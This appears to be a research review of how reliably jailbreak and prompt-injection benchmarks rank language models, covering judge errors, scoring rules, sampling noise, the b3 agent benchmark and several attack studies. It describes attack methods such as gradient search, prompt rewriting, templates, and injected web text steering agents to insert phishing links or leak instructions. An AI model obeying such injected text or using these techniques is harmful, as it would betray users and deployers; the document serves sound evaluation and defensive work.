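The success rate of the worst single attack is a suitable measure when the threat is that one person finds a jailbreak that works on many goals and passes it on. However, testers can easily overestimate this rate. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 20%, and the testers try them on 50 goals. If the results are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 29% on average, purely by chance. A model tested with more attacks will therefore tend to look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between choosing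 the best attack on the test goals and choosing it on separate goals. The second method avoids this problem.

Maple and colleagues recommend the union to defenders who are deciding what to fix, since it includes every goal that any tested version reached. Using the union means assuming a capable attacker. Someone without medical or chemical training may be unable to tell which of 50 answers is correct, so the union may overstate how much they would gain from trying many attacks.

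The cheapest-success rule measures how much effort a success takes, not only whether the attacker eventually succeeds. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying until it works will spend *c*/*p* on average. An attack that costs one cent per attempt and works 2% of the time costs 50 cents per success. One that costs two dollars per attempt and works half the time costs four dollars per success, although its success rate is 25 times as high.

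By this rule, breaking model A takes 50 attempts on average for any goal, while breaking model B takes two for a fifth of the goals and is impossible for the rest. A single average would hide that difference, so testers also need to report the share of unbroken goals. AISI similarly measures attacker effort in expert time, and Nasr and colleagues measure it by the median number of queries.

Feng and colleagues instead measured how many attempts per goal an attack needs to achieve 95% of the goals. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the random letter changes needed 484 attempts and Jailbreak-R1, a trained attacker model, needed 320. These counts don't include the computation per attempt, so they would not show which attack needed less in total if writing a prompt with Jailbreak-R1 took much more computation than changing some letters.

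### Near-duplicate attacks

Testers often include several variants of the same attack, which can change the mean success rate even if the variants reach no new goals. Suppose attack P reaches 50% of goals on model V and 10% on model W, while attack Q reaches 10% on V and 40% on W. The mean is 30% for V and 25% for W, so W looks safer. If the testers add two near-copies of Q that reach the same goals as the original, the mean falls to 20% for V and rises to 32.5% for W. Now V looks safer, even though the union, the share of goals reached by at least one attack, hasn't changed for either model.

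Variants that always fail also distort the mean. Of the 36 versions of bijection learning that Maple and colleagues ran on Mistral 7B, 15 never succeeded. Leaving those out would raise the mean from 16% to 27% and leave the union at 100%. Testers can average the variants of each attack, then average across attacks, but they still have to decide which attacks count as variants of each other.

Adding copies of an attack leaves the union unchanged only if they succeed on the same goals as the original. When the model's responses are random, each copy is another attempt, and the repeated-attempt formula applies. Adding 20 copies of an attack with a 2% chance of success would raise the union considerably. The union therefore favours models that were attacked fewer times, and a ranking based on it requires the same number of attempts for every model.

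### Requiring repeated success

Testers can also use a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. This rule is relevant to attackers who need reliability, such as someone who sells a jailbreak to customers or needs a model's help with every step of a long project.

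If the stricter rule requires two successes in a row, the attack achieves 0.04% of its goals on model A and 5% on model B. Model B looks worse however many successes this rule requires, whereas under the union rule model A looks worse with 12 or more attempts.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested a version of this rule with four attacks, five open-weight models and two judges. Their abstract reports that success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak must succeed more than once. Their detailed results show a drop of 12 to 24 points when the rule requires ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks kept the same order, with PAIR ahead of both the related method TAP and Best-of-N, which tries many random changes to the request.

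The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives the number of test prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. The drop is also weak evidence of how reliably the attacks work on the models, because the ten verdicts came from asking the judge repeatedly, and the judge's answers were partly random. When Monteuuis and colleagues turned that randomness off, the success rate was the same after ten verdicts as after one.

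## Can errors in judging the responses change the ranking?

A wrong verdict on a response changes a model's score, and enough wrong verdicts can change its rank. A change in rank depends less on how many mistakes the judge makes than on whether it makes more of them on some models or attacks than on others.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If an attack really succeeds on a share α of the goals, and the attacker gets one response per goal, the expected score is

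$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from their other figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
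| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much worse only because the judge is more likely to call its responses harmful. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the accuracy is the same for both. The judge could even put the models in the wrong order. If the true rate for A were 70%, its expected score would be 58%, and it would still look safer than B.

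A judge distorts a ranking much less if its error rates are the same on every model. The expected score is then FPR + (TPR − FPR)α, which rises with α as long as the judge flags real successes more often than failures. The models' expected scores therefore stay in the right order, but the gaps between them shrink. In this example TPR − FPR is 0.6, so a true gap of ten points becomes six, and testers need nearly three times as many goals to detect it.

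### How attacks produce judging errors

Different attacks produce different kinds of output, so adding an attack to an ensemble can add a new kind of judging error. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which add strings of nonsense to a request may cause the target to give rambling answers that judges mistake for compliance. Judging errors also vary by target model. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

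Attacks that make many attempts give the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and its errors are independent. The six-attack ensemble produces 727 responses per goal. Even if all of them are harmless, the judge will flag at least one about 52% of the time. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to allow for the false-positive rate when they assess attacks with many attempts, and to check the flagged responses by hand where they can.

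Some attacks also use a judge's verdicts to guide their search. They may find responses that the judge wrongly labels as harmful instead of responses that are harmful.

### How accurate are the judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judge models with human labels. The researchers ran five attacks, including repeated plain requests, on four open-weight models using 100 HarmBench goals. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, flagged responses as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

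Only 1,437 of the responses, or 22%, were harmful by that standard. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) To test the other judges, the researchers chose 2,746 responses so that half were harmful for each pair of model and attack, and guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy varied with the combination of model and attack. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B.

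The sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT had rated as successful attacks, so it leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. These figures therefore don't show that judges guess at random in an ordinary test. The sample also can't show how many real successes judges miss, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had rated as safe.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much higher accuracy on two other sets of human labels. On 400 responses that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88% of the time, and JADES, the best of six judges, was right 92% of the time. On 330 responses without refusals, JADES reached 95%, although calling every response a failure would have scored 78%. On the same 330 responses, the judge from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, but only 65% of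 the responses it flagged as successful attacks really were. The judges therefore seem good at recognising refusals but much less reliable on responses that look like compliance.

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tended to make the same mistakes. Their averaged scores showed no clear correlation with the human ratings, and on several goals nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. Requiring two judges to agree, as the six-attack study did, therefore removes fewer false positives than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

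### Changes in the ranking of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a comparison of attacks in which Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, had the highest success rate. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful, Best-of-N fell to last place.

That correction describes an attacker who stops at the first response the judge flags. A real attacker could read the response, see that it was useless and keep going. The paper's calculations show that the chance of at least one real success rises as an attack collects more flagged responses for the same goal. Best-of-N's uncorrected rate is too high, but ranking it last probably understates what it could do with its full budget. The paper doesn't report whether correcting the scores would reorder the four models.

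In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of its built-in judges apply simple rules, such as searching for refusal phrases. The researchers compared the built-in judges with one based on Grok 4.1, using about 23,000 responses from three models.

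The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on 97% of responses in one category and about 1% in another. Comparing attack categories by success rate could therefore give very different results depending on which judge is used.

To find out whether Grok or the built-in judges were right more often, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Grok agreed with it 89% of the time and the built-in judges 72%. On malware requests, the built-in judge agreed only 21% of the time. GPT-5.2 is also imperfect, but it matched a human's labels on 93% of a sample of 200. A majority vote of three judge models did slightly worse than Grok alone, which again suggests that choosing a good judge helps more than adding judges.

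### Changes in the ranking of models

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording the judge's instructions changes model rankings. Six models answered 400 plain HarmBench requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions that differed in wording but used the same definition of harm.

The scores varied a lot across wordings. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Yet the average Kendall's tau between two rankings was 0.89, so two wordings typically disagreed about the order of less than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 came last under every wording, and MiniMax M2 came first or tied for first. Only models with similar scores, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed places. This fits the formula, since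 stricter wording raised most models' scores together.

Copyright requests, a quarter of the goals, caused much of the movement. Their measured rate varied by almost 40 points between wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. A ranking without them would probably be more stable. But the test used no jailbreaks, so it leaves out the judging errors that attacks cause. In a second experiment with three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, though the wording changed along with the judge model. Zhang had no human labels, so can't say which ranking was closest to the truth.

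Beyer and colleagues give an example where human labels were available. OpenAI had reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 public prompts. An automated judge gave safe-response rates of about 87.5% for o1 and 79% for Claude, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90% respectively, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance (p ≈ 0.38). The order stayed the same, but the evidence for it was much weaker, because the automated judge's rate was 11 points too low for Claude and only 4.5 points too low for o1.

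The same researchers compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses from 25 models. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by up to 24 points for some models and 25 for some attacks, but by much less for others. At least one of the judges must therefore make more errors on some models than on others, which is the condition for a false ranking.

### Chance and settings

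Even a perfect judge can't prevent errors that come from testing too few goals. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used only 40, 50 or 100. If an attack succeeds on 50 goals out of 100, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

or 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 7 points, so they need to be roughly 14 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the true rates are 45% and 50%, the safer model will get the worse score more than one time in five.

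Testers can detect smaller differences by comparing the models goal by goal, since both face the same goals. Suppose the attack succeeds only on A for 15 goals, only on B for 5, and has the same result on both for the other 80. The gap is ten points, but if the models were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Readers can't make this comparison when a paper publishes only the totals.

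Technical settings also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with different reasonable message formats, numerical precisions and filters for invalid prompts, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of that spread could be chance, because they used 100 goals. A blank token that Llama 2 produces at the start of each response had a larger effect. GCG succeeded on 91% of goals when the software accounted for the token and 63% when it didn't. A mistake like this can change a ranking because it makes only the models that produce such a token look safer.

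A similar bias can come from the attack's target output. Many gradient searches look for a prompt that makes the model begin its response with a fixed phrase of agreement. Some models rarely begin that way even when they comply. This makes the search harder, so these models seem more robust than they are.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to have people check the judge on every combination of model and attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for each new attack or defence, which takes an afternoon for a single paper. Checking 100 responses for every combination of six attacks and 33 models would take 19,800 labels, or 330 hours at one minute each. Human labels also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry over into the estimates of the judge's error rates.

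With estimates of those rates, testers can turn the formula round and recover the true success rate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For both models A and B, this gives 0.30/0.6, or 50%. This correction applies when there is one response per goal, and the union rule needs a more complicated one.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate how many human labels the correction needs. In their example, the judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, and about 200 labels narrow the 95% interval to less than ten points. But the measured score in that example equals the false-positive rate, so the corrected score is zero and the interval can extend only upward. For the same judge with a measured score of 50%, their formula requires nearly 900 labels, split evenly between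 successes and failures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating a judge's error rates on one model and using them for all models, which saves labels, can reverse a comparison. On biology exam questions, one judge's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Sharing the error rates between these models produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

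The correction also works badly when the judge is weak, because it divides every error by TPR − FPR. If half the responses in a sample are harmful, a judge with 55% accuracy has a TPR − FPR of only 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score. For responses as hard to judge as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, testers would need a better judge for the correction to be much use.

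Better automated judging can be cheap. In the Garak experiment, replacing the built-in judges for a few attack categories raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan. Replacing more of them raised it to 88.6% for $1.66, while replacing all of them cost $5.25 and added less than a point. The built-in judges' rules were more accurate in a few categories, so the best arrangement kept some of them.

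Testers can also keep only the goals that are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a set of 41 such goals, on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. The researchers chose the goals using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. The smaller set also widens the 95% interval around a 50% success rate from about ±10 points to about ±15. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the researchers suggest, a test built this way will be less informative about models whose main weakness is propaganda.

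## Do rankings hold when new attacks are drawn from the same source?

The makers of a published attack set could have collected many other sets by the same method. If another of those sets would have ranked the models differently, the published ranking depends partly on chance. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the most direct test of this. It comes from researchers at the security company Lakera, ETH Zürich, AISI and the University of Oxford, and its benchmark is called b3.

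### Ten agents at three levels of defence

An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly as it works through a task. Each b3 scenario pauses a fictional agent just before one of these calls and inserts an attack into the text the model is about to read. This tests the model separately from the software around it. In one scenario, text from a travel website is meant to make a planning agent put a phishing link in an itinerary. In others, an attacker tries to extract a cycling-coach agent's confidential instructions, slip malicious code past a coding assistant, or make a chatbot talk only about Winnie the Pooh.

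Every scenario has three levels of defence. The first gives the model minimal security instructions. The second has a more elaborate system prompt and, in some scenarios, a larger amount of harmless text around the attack. The third uses the first level's prompt but has the model review its own response, and the attack scores zero if the model objects. A model's result at the third level therefore depends partly on how well it judges its own responses.

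Bazinska and colleagues collected the attacks through an online game, randomly assigning each of 947 players to one of seven models. After each attempt, the player saw a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 75 unlocked the next level. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

The researchers then ran every successful attack on all seven models and averaged its scores. For each scenario and level, they kept the seven best attacks, 210 in all. These averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the attacks they later released publicly.

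### The score and its confidence interval

The benchmark runs a scenario's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, which makes 3,150 responses per model. The vulnerability score of model *m* is the average

$$V(m)=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i,\ell}\frac{1}{21}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}s_k(a,i,\ell)$$

where *i* is the scenario, ℓ the level, *a* the attack and *k* the repetition. Each *s* lies between 0 and 1 and can be a partial success, such as the share of the secret instructions that the model revealed. The score is thus a mean over attacks and not a share of goals reached.

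Most of these scores come from fixed rules, such as comparing texts or checking which tool the model called. Bazinska and colleagues avoided judge models in the game because players might have attacked the judge instead of completing the task. With fixed rules, b3 avoids many of the judging errors that affect jailbreak tests.

The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the five scores for each attack and recomputing the total, keeping the attacks and scenarios fixed. The interval therefore estimates how much the score would vary if they ran the same attacks again, but not how much it would vary with different attacks. If each attack either always worked or never worked, the interval would have zero width, even if the attacks were unrepresentative.

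Bazinska and colleagues covered 31 models in the first version of their paper, in October 2025, and 34 in the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Among the models run with reasoning on, scores ranged from 0.20 for Grok 4, the most secure, to 0.59 for Qwen3 32B.

### Changing the attacks

Bazinska and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and compared the new ranking with the original.

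| Change | What the researchers did | Spearman's rho with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks | Kept 630 attacks instead of 210 | Plotted, no figure given |
| Equal shares | Took one attack per source model for each scenario and level | Plotted, no figure given |
| Own attacks left out | Ignored each model's scores on attacks that players wrote against it | 1 (no change) |
| Weaker attacks | Removed attacks scoring above 0.75 on any model, then selected as before | Plotted, no figure given |
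| Best attack | Used the highest-scoring attack instead of the mean | Plotted, no figure given |
| New scenarios | Had a language model adapt the attacks to ten new scenarios | 0.75 |
| Re-adapted attacks | Had the language model adapt those attacks back to the original scenarios | 0.57 |

The paper concludes that the ranking is robust to the choice of attacks and that the quality of the attacks matters most. The main text reports that switching from the mean to the best attack has no effect on the ranking, but the appendix claims only that the ranking does not strongly depend on this change.

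Several of these changes are too small to test the conclusion. The 630 attacks presumably include the original 210, since the researchers took the top 21 for each scenario and level instead of the top seven. Using the best attack instead of the mean still relies on the same 210. Rankings that share so much data will tend to agree even if new attacks would give a different order.

Players who spent hours attacking GPT-4o may have found weaknesses peculiar to it, and leaving out their attacks when scoring GPT-4o removes that bias. But the researchers also selected the 210 attacks for their average success on all seven models in the game, so even the remaining attacks were chosen partly for their success on GPT-4o. Reassuringly, the models in the game had about the same average score as those outside it.

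The new scenarios kept the original routes of attack, or similar ones, but gave the attacker different aims, and no human had written attacks for them. Some of the scoring also changed. According to Inspect Evals' *b3*, the documentation of the benchmark's public code, two scoring methods were used only in these additional experiments, including one that used GPT-4.1-mini to detect sexual content. A correlation of 0.75 despite these changes is fairly encouraging.

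The result for the re-adapted attacks is more troubling because this test used the original scenarios. Only the attacks differed, and they were the same human attacks, rewritten twice by a language model. Yet the correlation was lower than with new scenarios. Bazinska and colleagues take this as evidence that good attacks matter more to the ranking than the choice of scenarios.

### How many models were in the comparison?

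The researchers report that a correlation of 0.75 is higher than about 97% of random rankings would produce, and 0.57 is higher than about 90% would. Those percentages are far too low for 34 models, because only about two random rankings in 10,000 would reach 0.57.

Neither the paper nor the code's documentation gives the number of models in these comparisons, but the reported percentages suggest it was probably seven. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Of these, 167 (3.3%) have a rho of at least 0.75 with a given ranking, and 504 (exactly 10%) have a rho of at least 0.57, which matches both reported figures. No other number fits, because with fewer than seven models, or with eight, untied rankings cannot produce a rho that rounds to 0.75, and with nine or more, a rho of 0.57 would be higher than that of at least about 94% of random rankings.

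The game also has seven models, so the researchers probably ran these checks on those models alone. Their plot compares all the variations with a single distribution of random rankings, which suggests that the other checks also covered seven models.

The number matters because a correlation between short rankings is very imprecise. Between random rankings of *n* models, rho has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

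$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

or 0.41 for seven models and 0.17 for 34. The table shows what a measured rho of 0.57 would mean for different numbers of models. The intervals are approximate and treat the models as a random sample from a larger population.

| Models compared | Random rankings that reach 0.57 | 95% interval for the underlying rho |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | −0.32 to 0.93 |
| 15 | About 1.3% | 0.08 to 0.84 |
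| 34 | About 0.02% | 0.29 to 0.76 |

With seven models, the result is compatible with anything from no agreement to almost perfect agreement. The difference between 0.75 and 0.57 could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that attacks matter more than scenarios.

Beating random rankings is a low standard, since we would expect two tests of the same weakness to be related. Suppose the original order of seven models is A, B, C, D, E, F, G. The order C, D, A, B, G, F, E has a rho of 0.57 with it, although every model except F has moved two places and the original winner is now third. Even with a rho of 0.75, the winner could fall to fourth. A developer using b3 to choose the most secure model would not call either ranking stable.

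The players produced more than 1,000 successful attacks per scenario on average, enough for a better test. The researchers could divide these at random into two halves, select the strongest attacks from each half, and rank all 34 models on each selection. The two rankings would share no attacks, so their correlation would show directly how much the ranking depends on which attacks the players happened to find. This would be expensive, because one run of the full set of models costs thousands of dollars, according to Lakera.

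### Strong attacks stay private

Bazinska and colleagues kept their best attacks out of the public data, partly to stop developers from training models on them. Anyone who runs the public version therefore uses weaker attacks than those behind the published ranking. The researchers report that attack quality affected the ranking more than any other choice, so the most secure models in the public version may not be the same as those in the published ranking.

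Lakera also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells Lakera Guard, which protects AI applications against attacks, and advertises it alongside Bazinska's (2026) guide, *How to Run the Backbone Breaker Benchmark (B3)*. The company therefore has a reason to show that models are vulnerable without added protection and that its benchmark is dependable, but no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another's. Two of the paper's seven authors work at AISI, which doesn't sell such products.

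### Replaying attacks from a live contest

A later contest allows a similar comparison with more models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, show no sign of it in its final answer. The organisers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and ran them against every model.

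The models ranked broadly the same in the replay as in the live contest. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust both times, with an attack success rate of 0.5% in the contest and 2.5% in the replay. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank changed most noticeably. It was the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, at 8.5%, but in the replay its 45% was lower than Nova 1 Premier's 51% and Qwen3 VL's 53%.

Some of the agreement follows from how the organisers built the replay set. They did not exclude attacks that had already worked on the model under test, and more of the attacks came from successes against weak models. Only 44 of the 2,679 came from successes against Opus 4.5, so Opus faced few attacks designed for it. Both sides of the comparison also draw on the same pool of techniques, as in FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert attacks.

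Scores depended heavily on which model an attack had beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but between 25% and 64% on the more vulnerable models. A replay set containing only attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL would barely separate the two Claude models. This is a good reason to check the rankings with an equal share of attacks from each source model, as Bazinska and colleagues did, and to publish the resulting correlation.

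### Does reasoning make a model more secure?

Bazinska and colleagues ran 13 models twice, once with reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) at a medium setting and once with it off or at its minimum. Most were more secure with reasoning, but two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, were less secure. For the 31-model version, Lakera reports that reasoning reduced vulnerability by about 15% on average.

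The paper notes that this contradicts the results of an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't, although those models differ in many other ways. The conflict is milder than it sounds, because Zou and colleagues had only two proper comparisons, compared with 13 in b3, and called their evidence inconclusive.

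The attackers also differed. In the contest, people could talk with the agent and change their approach after each reply. They often planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which suggests that attackers may be able to exploit reasoning. The attacks in b3 are fixed and can't adjust to a model that has started to reason. But adapting to replies can't explain the whole difference, because Zou and colleagues also replayed selected attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested only in the replay.

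The way b3 selected its attacks may have exaggerated the benefit of reasoning. Four of the seven models in the game (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku) had no reasoning mode. Choosing attacks by their average success across all seven therefore favours attacks that work on models that don't reason, and some of these would probably fail once a model reasons. The gap might be smaller with attacks collected only from players facing reasoning models.

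Dziemian and colleagues' replayed attacks also succeeded less often on Kimi K2 with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%), a proportional reduction close to Lakera's average. If anything, the choice of attacks was biased against the reasoning version, because the contest had included only that version and some of the replayed attacks had succeeded against it. However, b3 lists the two versions as separate models, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

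## Do rankings hold when the kind of attack changes?

Two sets of attacks from the same game or contest come from the same players, follow the same rules and use many of the same techniques. Switching from fixed templates to gradient search, or from single messages to long conversations, changes the attacks much more. Several studies have run different kinds of attack on the same models, so we can compare the rankings directly.

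### Three attacks on nine models

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against three attacks. They used GCG, a gradient search; a version of PAIR, a rewriting attack, with a 7-billion-parameter attacker model; and JailBroken, a template attack that chose at random from a small set of fixed disguises. Each attack could send the target up to ten prompts per goal and stopped at the first success. The researchers used 200 HarmBench goals and ran every test with ten random seeds.

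Four of the models come from successive stages of training Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. The base model had no safety training. The developers trained it first on example answers (SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check (RLVR).

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
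| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Tulu 3 DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Tulu 3 base | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These success rates give a Spearman's rho of 0.71 between gradient search and rewriting, 0.92 between gradient search and templates, and 0.89 between rewriting and templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 goals from JailbreakBench. When the attack stayed the same and the goals changed, rho was between 0.96 and 0.99, so the ranking depended more on the attack than on the goals. However, some goals appear in both benchmarks, which makes the two sets of results more alike.

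Much of the agreement between attacks comes from three models. Under every attack, Tulu 3 SFT ranked as the most robust, and Qwen2.5 0.5B and the Tulu 3 base model ranked as the weakest. Among the other six, rho falls to 0.71 between gradient search and templates, 0.62 between rewriting and templates, and zero between gradient search and rewriting. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but their order is the hardest to guess without a test.

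The order of the Tulu 3 training stages was the same under all three attacks. SFT was the most robust, followed by DPO, RLVR and the base model. Three random orderings of four models would agree only once in 576 times, although the base model's last place is no surprise. The gap between DPO and RLVR under gradient search is only two points, and it disappears on JailbreakBench. SFT has a large lead under every attack, which is good evidence that the later training made Tulu 3 easier to jailbreak.

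### When safety training makes one attack easier

Qwen3 4B accounts for most of the disagreement between gradient search and rewriting. Without that model, the rho between the two attacks rises from 0.71 to 0.95. Qwen3 4B SafeRL is the same model after additional reinforcement learning for safety. This training reduced the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised that of gradient search from 36% to 67%. It made little difference to templates, whose success rate fell from 86% to 83%. Whether the safety training appears to have worked therefore depends on whether the tester uses gradient search or rewriting.

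Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and the reversal also appears on JailbreakBench, where the success rate of gradient search rose from 28% to 63% and that of rewriting fell from 96% to 74%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to resist natural-language attacks because its safety training used them. They think gradient search, by contrast, finds text unlike anything in that training.

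The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Both attacks also have weaknesses. The gradient search ran for ten steps with 128 candidate changes per step, so it tried at most 1,280 candidates per goal, 1/200 of the number GCG usually tries. A full search might break both versions of the model on nearly every goal, and the reversal would then reflect only how quickly the attack breaks each version.

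In the rewriting tests, the judge compared each response with the rewritten prompt instead of the original goal. In an example from the paper's appendix, successive rewrites turned a request about piracy into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the answer as a successful attack. The success rates for rewriting are therefore probably too high. Part of the apparent benefit of safety training could also come from the trained model refusing more of these harmless rewrites.

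The comparison can also depend on the subject of the request. Under the template attack, safety training made Qwen3 4B considerably harder to break on harassment requests. But on cybercrime and illegal activities, attackers got more successes from the safety-trained version for the same amount of computation.

### Counting the attacker's computation

A gradient search uses far more computation per prompt than a template attack, so limiting both to ten prompts does not equalize their effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also measured effort in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations.

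For a model with 7 billion parameters, writing a 250-token response takes about 3.5 trillion operations. One step of the gradient search tests 128 candidates and calculates a gradient, which counts as three more passes through the model. With a 100-token prompt, each step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 183 trillion operations.

The researchers' main measure is the computation an attack has used by the time it succeeds on half the goals:

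$$C_{@0.5}=\min_k\{\bar C_k : R_k\ge 0.5\}$$

Here *R*ₖ is the share of goals reached within *k* prompts, and *C̄*ₖ is the average computation per goal up to that point, including the judge's.

| Attack | Qwen3 4B (trillions of operations) | Qwen3 4B SafeRL (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Never reached half the goals | 189.0 |
| Rewriting | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |

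The ranking still reverses when attacks are measured by the computation they need. After safety training, the model took less computation to break by gradient search but more to break by rewriting. Against rewriting, the original model was slightly more robust when the attacker had little computation, but the safety-trained version was more robust when the attacker had more.

An attacker who could choose any method would have little reason to use gradient search. One who wanted to reach half the goals with the least effort would use templates on all nine models, and safety training raised the effort required on Qwen3 4B by about 16%. One who wanted to reach as many goals as possible would use rewriting on the original model, which succeeded 98% of the time, and templates on the safety-trained version, which succeeded 83% of the time. The safety-trained model is therefore the better choice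 against either attacker, despite its poor result under gradient search.

The computation an attack needs is less suitable for comparing models of different sizes. Gradient search took 20 times as much computation against Qwen2.5 7B as against the 0.5B model, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as evidence that larger models resist it better. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes much more computation even if the attacker needs no more steps. The success rate also fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence that the larger model is more robust.

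The compute needed for templates rose only 2.8-fold, partly because the judge's compute doesn't grow with the size of the target. A 300-token response from the smallest model takes about 0.3 trillion operations, but the measured total was 8.2 trillion. Most of that must come from the judge, which an attacker who reads the responses would not need.

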